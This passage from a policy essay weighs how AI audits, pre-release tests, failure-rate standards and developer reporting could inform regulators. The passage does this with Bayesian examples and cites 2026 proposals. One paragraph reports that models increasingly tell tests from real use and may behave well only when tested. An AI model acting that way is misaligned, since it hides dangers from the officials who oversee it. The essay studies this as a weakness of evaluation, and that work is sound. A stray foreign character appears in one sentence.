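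Winter and Bullock go further and say that governments should be willing to spend an "almost unlimited" amount on preparing to regulate. The value of information has a limit, however. At a probability of 0.087, even a study that was never wrong could save only 1.56, the entire expected loss without it. Winter and Bullock have in mind a technology as important as the Industrial Revolution, so their H is enormous and the limit would be high, but it would still matter which preparations the money bought. They are more persuasive about timing, because hiring experts and arranging secure tests takes years, and a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will get its answers after much of the harm has occurred.

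### The 2026 proposals for tests and audits

Some audits could not change a government's decision, whatever they found. Suppose an auditor flags 10 percent of harmful systems and 5 percent of harmless ones. If theמו probability that a system is harmful is 0.05 before the audit, a warning raises it to 0.095 and a clean report lowers it to 0.047. Both are below a bar of 0.10, so the government should not regulate in either case. An auditor who depends on the developer for future work, or who only checks that the developer followed its own procedures, could easily be this uninformative.

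Tests of the models themselves may miss harm too. Bengio and colleagues report an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. They add that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test, the test will detect fewer dangers, and officials should be less reassured by a clean result.

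*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes replacing process standards with standards for results. A public body would first decide how often a high-risk system may fail, and developers would then have to show statistically that their system fails less often than that. Aviation has long worked this way, with a limit of one in a billion for the most serious failures. This would give regulators a number they could act on, but it would require a lot of testing. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. For a limit of one in a billion, they would need about three billion. The approach therefore suits frequent, measurable mistakes, such as a medical tool missing a diagnosis, much better than rare catastrophes.

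The framework in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) would probably produce the most usable evidence for decisions about particular uses. An assessor would set the standard of evidence before testing where possible, and would have to justify it by how severe the errors are and whether people can reverse them. This would make it harder for a company to weaken the standard after a bad result, or for a campaigner to tighten it after a good one. The developer would supply general evidence about the system, and the organization using it would have to show that this evidence applies to its own circumstances. For example, a city buying facial recognition software could not rely on a general accuracy score alone, but would also have to consider how its police would use the matches. The framework also forbids combining results into a single score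 that hides a serious weakness.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers agree, calls on governments to set up more "evidence-generating reporting" by leading developers. Such reporting could supply the data that outsiders lacked in the Autosteer and carbon cases, but its usefulness would depend largely on whether companies have to report the same things in the same way. A count of incidents, for example, is hard to interpret if nobody knows how many people used the system.

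The compulsory outside testing recommended to California's governor could be more informative, but only if testers measure marginal risk and publish reassuring results as well as alarming ones. Because models change quickly, tests that the state can repeat every few months may be more useful than a single thorough study.

Nobody has published detection and false-alarm rates for AI audits, so a government can't yet do this calculation with real numbers. It could measure these rates by giving auditors a set of models, some with dangerous faults planted by researchers, and counting how many faults the auditors find and how many sound models they flag. Bianchi and colleagues tested their paper checker in much the same way.
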